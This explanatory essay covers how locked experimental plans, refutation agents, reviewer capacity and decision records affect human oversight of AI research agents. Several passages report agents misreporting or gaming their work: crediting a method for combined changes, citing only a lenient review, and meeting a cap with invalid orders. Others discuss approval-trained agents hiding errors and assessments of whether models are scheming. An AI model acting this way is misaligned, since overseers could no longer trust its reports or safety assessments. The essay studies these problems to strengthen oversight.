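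A branch that depends on the difference between the methods can raise the false-positive rate. The laboratory can check this by running the whole plan, branches included, on thousands of simulated datasets with no effect and counting how often it ends in "supported". Each additional branch makes the plan harder to read and check, so it is better to plan for the few problems that seem likely and leave the rest to people.

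### Adaptive trials

Some clinical trials change in response to their own results, following rules already in the protocol. The International Council for Harmonisation released a draft guideline on these adaptive designs, E20, for public comment in June 2025. The draft defines them as designs that allow planned changes based on an interim analysis of the accumulating data. Investigators may, for example, stop early, enlarge the trial, drop a treatment, concentrate on one group of patients or assign more patients to one treatment. They must still control false positives and restrict who sees the interim results.

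An adaptive design can use the evidence from its first stage, which the locked test after a free search leaves out. Suppose a laboratory tests four variations of a training method and continues with the best one, which has a z of 2.5. The corresponding one-sided p-value is 0.6%. Multiplying it by four, to allow for the choice among variations, gives 2.5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96. The laboratory then trains new copies of that variation, and on their own they give a z of 1.2. With equal weights for the two stages, the combined result is:

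combined z = (1.96 + 1.2) / √2 = 2.23

This is above 1.96, the threshold for a one-sided 2.5% test, although the new copies alone would have fallen well short. The laboratory has to fix the weights before the first stage and keep them, even if it then trains more copies in the second. It also has to list the four variations at the start, so an agent could not add a fifth to the same test halfway through.

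### Reporting every analysis in a family

Where several analyses are equally defensible, the plan can require all of them. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, show what can happen otherwise. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find none. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. For comparison, the table gives both results for an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood:

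| Agent's instruction | Change in depression score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The numbers are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting. The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second agent had mostly found a less precise way to measure the effect. Seeing all the defensible analyses together would make this obvious.

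The plan has to state how it will combine the family of analyses into a verdict. In the sycophancy experiment, three exclusion rules, two ways to treat unreadable replies and two scoring models would make 12 analyses. A program could calculate the median reduction in caving across all 12. It could then recalculate that median for each of the 252 ways to divide the ten final copies into two groups of five. If the method does nothing, the real division has a 4.8% chance of being among the 12 divisions with the largest median reductions. This gives a valid test without a separate correction for running several analyses, even though the analyses overlap heavily.

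The list of analyses should be fixed in advance, and choosing it takes an expert's judgement, because several poor analyses can hide what one good one would reveal.

### When a fresh test is cheap

Confirmatory tests are often very cheap in AI experiments. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) ran language models through simulated laboratory searches and registered six comparisons of different instructions. One comparison was significant after correction for all six. In it, an explicit rule for choosing the final candidate raised DeepSeek V3.1's average score by 0.070 (adjusted p = 0.0075). They then fixed a plan for repeating that comparison on 120 new seeds, and the gain shrank to 0.008 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.052).

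The model's average score with the rule was 7.736 both times. Without the rule, it rose from 7.664 to 7.728, so the original baseline was probably low by chance. Registration and correction had not prevented a misleading result, but a fresh test exposed it. Such tests can be inexpensive. Karim and Keon's runs with two other models cost about $20 and $72.

At these prices, a laboratory can let an agent explore almost without restriction and still test whatever it finds. But if an agent ran fresh tests of 100 worthless methods at the two-sided 5% level, two or three would appear to improve the score by chance. The harness should count confirmatory tests too. Requiring a second success on new data would reduce the expected number of false discoveries from 2.5 to about 0.06, but a real effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting would pass both only 64% of the time.

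Free exploration remains difficult when each test takes months, uses scarce material or cannot be undone. A laboratory that can afford only one training run of a very large model cannot use a second run to confirm what it notices in the first. It can explore with small models and lock the plan for the large one, but the large model may behave differently, as Wen and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4. In these cases, a laboratory should settle more of the plan beforehand and use branches or an adaptive design for foreseeable surprises.

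### How agents divide their measurements

Karim and Keon's main study measured how well agents choose between trying something new and checking something promising. Each simulated search imitates protein development. The 160,000 candidates are strings of four letters from an alphabet of 20, and each has a true value that the agent cannot see. The agent orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds. The program rejects orders for the 93% of candidates that do not work at all. About 15% of valid orders fail, and readings are typically off by about 7%. At the end the agent names one candidate, whose true value is the agent's score. The best possible score is 8.76.

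Karim and Keon used a computer-generated set of values and two sets from real protein experiments, with the names scrambled so that models could not answer from memory. For comparison, they wrote simple scripts, one of which picks new candidates one letter away from its current best and repeats its best measurement a fixed number of times per round.

| | Repeats, generated data | Score, generated data | Repeats, protein GB1 | Score, protein GB1 |
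|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The first three models spent most of their budget on candidates they had already ordered. They still spent about half or more of it this way when the readings were exact and repeats gave no new information. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the generated data, where it chose a candidate it had measured only once in 78% of its searches. The script had an advantage because Karim and Keon set its number of repeats afterwards to whatever worked best.

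Karim and Keon had also registered a cap on repeat orders, but they withdrew it before its main run because in trial runs the agents met it by proposing new names, most of which did not work. The cap did not address the reason for the repeats, which was that the agents were short of promising candidates. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates reduced repeats by 18 to 31 percentage points on the generated data. On GB1, the list raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. A clear summary of past readings changed the share of repeats by less than five points.

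A plan could not prescribe a better ratio in advance, because the right ratio depends on the data. The script did best with one repeat per round on the generated data and none on the proteins, where the top candidates differed enough to be ranked from one reading each. Reserving the end of the search for checking did not help much. When Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches and spent the last round re-testing its top three candidates, the re-tests recovered only about 23% of what the model had lost by choosing the wrong candidate.

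These agents had no tools and no memory beyond the record of their orders, and real laboratories may need more repeats, for example to detect instrument drift. Still, the study identifies a limit of the two-stage design. A locked final test can show that the chosen candidate is worse than it looked, but it cannot find a better one that the agent never tried.

### Agents that try to break a claim

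Fa and Culjak think agents should spend more effort on refutation. Each failed test eliminates a wrong program when an agent writes software, but more work on a fixed dataset mostly produces additional plausible stories. They propose that every non-experimental claim produced with an agent's help should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run checks that should fail if the result came from confounding, biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of analysis. Authors would submit analyses that others can run, and reviewers would have their own agents attack the main claim.

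Scientists already know they should try to refute their analyses, but doing so takes time they could spend on another paper. Fa and Culjak argue that agents remove this excuse, since an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily.

They point to POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues (2025) that tests a hypothesis through a series of its consequences. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, so that it can add tests without losing control of false positives. One standard conversion is:

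e = 1 / (2 × √p)

P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 become e-values of 5, 2.5 and 1.67. Their product is 20.8, just above the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. A p-value of 0.5 would become 0.71 and reduce the product. POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it only analyses existing databases. In one false positive, it found a significant link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in one type of blood cell, which it could wrongly take as evidence for a broader claim. Multiplying e-values does not correct for a test that has little to do with the hypothesis, and Szollosi and colleagues raise this objection against preregistration.

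A hostile agent can look for problems that a fixed plan doesn't check for because its writers didn't think of them, such as the unnoticed limit on reply length in the test-hardening study. This is most useful before the plan is final, when problems are easy to fix. Ding and colleagues warn that research agents' designs go largely unaudited. An agent may change the method, the dataset and a setting at once, then credit the method with the improvement. A second agent could spot the combined changes in a draft plan.

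The plan should also limit how many checks the hostile agent may run after the results are in, and state what would count as a refutation. If a real effect has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. A harsh critic can also misread sound results, as Balani and Panda's model did. If the agent finds a serious problem that the plan did not anticipate, people should register a new test of that problem on fresh data and publish the original verdict with the objection beside it.

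## Whether fixing the plan leaves humans in charge of the decisive choices

When one locked test follows a free search, people's main task is to approve the test's specification. The lock protects the choices of whoever wrote that specification. If an agent wrote it, people control those choices only as far as they understood what they approved.

### Writing a plan, approving it and signing it

A person who writes the plan for the sycophancy experiment has to choose what to compare the method with, and so has to think about the alternatives. If an agent drafts the plan, the reviewer sees one baseline and can reject it, but has to notice unprompted that a better one exists. A reviewer who signs the draft without reading it has decided only that the experiment may run.

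The record of an approval contains the same name, date and hash whether the signer reviewed the plan carefully or never read it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents cannot be authors because they cannot bear moral responsibility, and that the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose the agents' contribution and answer for the results. A signature identifies who must answer for the results, but it does not give that person any influence over the choice of baseline.

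A long series of approvals is also poor evidence that the plans were good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with and a survey of software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents. The practitioners described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, so repeated approval may reflect habit more than growing trust.

Clearer plans help people understand what they approve, but may also make them more willing to approve it. *Waypoint* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing a coding agent's plan part by part. Of 16 participants, 15 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do than the alternative they also tried. Their average willingness to let the agent carry out the plan on its own rose from 3.38 to 3.88, although they did not rate the plans as significantly more correct. A laboratory should judge such a tool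 by how many flawed plans its reviewers catch. It can also check in about a minute whether a reviewer understood a plan, by hiding it and asking what the baseline is, what else it could have been, and what result would count against the hypothesis.

### Reviewer hours against plans per day

Agents can draft plans much faster than people can read and understand them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer needs 45 minutes to read a one-page specification, consider other baselines and check how the attached code scores the results. If the reviewer can spare three hours a day, they can review four specifications a day.

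hours needed = plans per day × 0.75

minutes available for each plan = 180 / plans per day

| Plans per day | Hours needed | Minutes available for each plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 180 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 |
| 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 40 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 75 | 1.8 |

The reviewer can read four plans a day properly. If 12 arrive each day, the backlog grows by eight a day and reaches 160 after 20 working days. Clearing it would take another 40 working days even if no more plans arrived. The alternative is to spend 15 minutes on each plan, and later five, until the reviewer is signing plans without reading them properly.

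By the same estimate, the 12 studies that Tian and colleagues ran in 36 days would have needed about nine hours of reading, so their approval gates were realistic at that pace. By contrast, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that weeks of work by its agents created months of reviewing for the people in charge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts cannot understand.

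*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when output persistently exceeds the capacity to check it. One of its conditions is an open population of submitters who can easily produce more, as at a journal. A laboratory is better placed because it controls its own agents. It could set the harness to accept only four new plans a day, though some experiments would then never run. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a prototype built on a similar idea. It records what people asked of an agent, what the agent chose, what someone checked and who accepted the work. Work stays visibly marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it, so people can take it up at their own pace. They have not yet tested whether this improves research.

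Reading a random sample of plans takes less time than reading them all, but it is better suited to detecting a recurring problem than to stopping each flawed plan. Suppose that 40 plans arrive each day and 5% of them have a slanted baseline, which a reviewer always recognises when reading the plan. If the reviewer reads four randomly chosen plans a day, the chance of finding at least one slanted baseline in a five-day week is about two in three. The laboratory would probably learn that it had a problem, but 180 of the week's 200 plans would have gone ahead unread.

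A better way to save attention is to approve families of experiments, as Tian and colleagues did by approving studies instead of single runs. Forty experiments that differ only in stated ways might then need four approvals.

### Keeping control by choosing the measure

Optimists extend this idea by letting one human decision govern a whole programme of research. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect AI to explore, execute and optimise on a large scale while people remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) cites Branas and Levine, who similarly argue that research questions and final judgements about evidence should come from humans.

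Anthropic's work on alignment failures is probably the best example. People chose a few benchmarks for each of ten failures, and 1,601 proposed methods were judged against them. Since human research directions did not improve the agents' results in that work, a researcher with a spare week would have had more influence by improving a benchmark than by reviewing methods. The benchmarks were also few enough for people to inspect.

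People may be better than agents at judging evidence, too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams assisted by AI scored 91%, and teams led by AI scored about 37%. Newer models might do much better. Under a locked plan, people do most of this judging when they choose the measure and the decision rule.

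The optimistic view therefore depends on people being able to recognise a good measure. They usually can when the goal is a faster graphics program or a stronger battery, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that they often cannot in AI alignment.

### When people cannot judge the measure

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, considers a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current agents are not sabotaging the research, and argue that the assessment could still be disastrously wrong:

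1. Some research tasks have clear criteria, such as proving a theorem. Others are fuzzy, such as deciding what a paper implies, and on some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Alignment depends on these tasks, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger.
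3. Training agents on human approval teaches them to produce work that looks right to people. The errors that remain are concentrated among those that people are least likely to notice.
4. Many fields correct such errors when later experiments fail. In alignment, the correction might come only after someone had deployed a misaligned AI.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

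Even correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment if they share an assumption. Suppose a laboratory initially puts the chance that a model is scheming at 20%. (These numbers are invented too.) It runs ten tests, each of which a scheming model would pass half the time and a harmless model would always pass. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming model would pass every test if it were false:

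chance that a scheming model passes all ten = 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

chance of scheming after ten passes = (0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

That is about 1 in 40, a hundred times the first estimate, even though no individual study contains a mistake. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more than ten studies.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often undetected errors occur, since such errors are by definition hard to count. They concede that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. Some evidence suggests that agents make the same mistakes as one another. In the project described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there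 was no effect. A statistician would spot this error at once, but Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about errors that a statistician would miss, so it remains plausible but largely untested.

### What a lock does to a wrong measure

A locked plan partly addresses the argument. It stops an agent from waiting until the experiment has run and then choosing whichever of several flawed measures makes the results look best. But it cannot correct a flaw in the measure that people approved.

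The sycophancy specification has such a flaw, because it never tests how the model responds to a user who is right. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on caving and lose nothing on capability, so the verdict would be "supported", even though the model would also reject valid corrections. A reviewer could read and understand the whole plan and still miss this. Running 18 seeds for each method instead of five would shrink the margin of error from 1.9 points to 1, but that would make the laboratory more confident in the wrong conclusion.

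In this sense the lock entrenches a wrong measure, but it also makes the mistake easier to trace. Once someone notices the flaw, the laboratory can search its plans for every experiment that used the measure and rerun those with an extra test in which the user is right. If each agent had chosen its own measure during the experiment, the laboratory would have to reconstruct what every experiment had measured.

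The danger increases when agents propose the measures. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people set targets and agents optimise towards them. In a later stage, agents invent the measures and people evaluate the finished research, as a funding body does. A hidden flaw in an agent's measure then passes into all the work that relies on it. Locking an experiment doesn't prevent this, because the pressure to please reviewers has already shaped the draft. For safety claims, people should therefore write the primary metric themselves, even if agents draft everything else.

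Plans could help a little with assumptions that several studies share. Each plan could list the assumptions, benchmarks and models its conclusion relies on, and the laboratory could decide how to combine the studies before seeing their results. Somebody would still have to estimate how likely each shared assumption is to be false, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust fuzzy judgements of that kind.

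### Who chooses the question

A plan also cannot protect choices made before it was written. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had agents choose their own questions and then carry out the studies. Humans guided the choice of topic only with a sentence or two in the instructions about where to look.

Those sentences seem to have strongly influenced what the agents chose to study. During development, Fujimura first set the field to computer science, and the agents mostly studied subjects such as data caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the field and suggested societal problems that an agent could study with open data. In the next run, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned such problems, and it chose to study the monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled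 comparison. An agent may also draw its subject from the conditions it runs under. In one earlier run, 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, which resembled the resource limits Fujimura had placed on the run.

For the evaluation, Fujimura froze the system, hashed every file and registered rules that required every run to be reported and prohibited reruns. In five runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. Four of the five studies they chose used the same kind of satellite data, although each agent worked separately. The instructions required a recent technology with public outputs and public data for checking the answers, and few technologies met those conditions. In effect, the instructions and the available data had narrowed the choice of questions before any agent made one.

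The registration fixed the system and the reporting rules but left the questions open by design. The plan was to run the system five more times after a pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as one of the five and never made the last run. Fujimura reports this as a deviation.

A second model, the critic, commented on each agent's five best questions. Its comments never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the rules did not let the agent use the critic's rankings or new topics it suggested. The comments changed how every study made its comparisons or measurements. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent switched its reference data from a computer-classified map to farmers' declarations.

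The results suggest that the choice of question was the weak point. External AI reviewers rated the papers well for correctness but poorly for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could have partly guessed the main answer from the study's setup. Having a person choose the question would add little time. The agents worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 hours before submitting a draft, while a person could read 15 candidate questions in a few minutes. The person should also see the questions the agent discarded, since it may have dropped an important one only because no public data existed.

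### Recording who decided

A locked plan records the choices but not who made them. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted.

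*Disclosure is not documentation* lists what a fuller record of AI use could contain, including the task, the model, the type of prompt, the handling of the output and the human checks. For an experiment, the most useful entries would probably concern the choices that can change the result. An invented record for the sycophancy experiment might read:

| Choice | Proposed by | Alternatives considered | Decided by |
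|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Researcher | Two suggested by the agent | Researcher |
| Baseline | Agent | The original model, without further training | Researcher, after asking why |
| Primary metric | Agent | None | Researcher, unchanged |
| Learning rates | Agent | Not recorded | Nobody |

A reader of the record would know to check the metric, which the researcher accepted from the agent without considering another. The specification's flaw is in that metric. The harness should create each entry when a person or agent makes the choice, because an agent writing the record at the end could add alternatives that nobody had considered.

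### A registry for safety experiments

Decision records stay with individual studies, but a public registry would show which studies exist. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers one for AI safety, linked to a journal that would publish results whatever they were. Researchers could then avoid repeating each other's failures, and automated researchers could learn from thousands of negative results, more than any person would have time to read.

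The post also describes an information hazard, the risk that knowledge helps someone cause harm. Publishing a plan for a dangerous experiment could draw attention to the idea, but leaving such plans out might create visible gaps in the registry that point a novice to the same idea. Researchers who registered a study and then withheld a dangerous result could also reveal something by not publishing it. The post concedes that the argument about gaps is too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the field. It still concludes that the registry is probably not a very good idea, mainly because it would be costly and unlikely to succeed, and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

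Agents make it more practical to report failed experiments because they can write them up with little effort. Someone would still have to check that the experiment was competent, since a badly run failure is almost no evidence about a method. To reduce the hazard of disclosing sensitive plans, a laboratory could register a numbered hash of each one and reveal the plan only to a trusted auditor, who could then count the experiments that never produced a report. However, other researchers would not know what the experiments were about, so they could not avoid duplicating them.

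### A second AI as reviewer

If people can't read every plan, another AI can read them first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer made, about as many as a second human did (25.8%). Roughly a quarter of the AI's points were unlike any that a human had raised. Adding one AI to a human reviewer is therefore useful. Adding several helps less, because two AIs overlapped on 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for two people.

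AI reviewers seem most reliable when they can run the code. In the project Maier describes, AI referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. When an editor turned referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion. The equivalent for a plan is to run the draft on practice data. Fujimura's AI reviewer worked from the full records and found that one agent had ignored its own rule for qualifying a result. The agent then withdrew the claim.

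The agent under review should not decide which criticism counts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents received conflicting reviews of their papers from several AI tools. Both gave too much weight to the one lenient review and cited it in their final reports, though expert human reviewers rejected both papers. A laboratory could send every serious objection to a person, along with the agent's reply. The person would not have to search for problems, but the reviewing model would largely determine which ones they see.

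### Where scientists want checks

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for science, grouped their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. As well as wanting a correct answer, the scientists might need to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they requested and what information it had accessed. A locked plan and a complete log can work well for checking the method, but a plan is much less useful for discovering an omitted source unless it states how the agent must search.

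The scientists interviewed did not agree on which tasks should be left to humans and which to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Ai2 calls the study exploratory and drew the participants from a network it had built through earlier surveys, so their views may not be typical. Their disagreement is still a reason to let each field decide which parts of a plan a person must write.

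Some participants also worried about losing expertise. One early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. If researchers stop designing experiments, they may lose the ability to recognise a bad design, and even a careful review would then be little better than approving the plan unread. A laboratory could guard against this by occasionally having its reviewers write their own plan before they see the agent's draft. This would keep them in practice, and comparing the two plans would reveal any alternatives the draft had left out.
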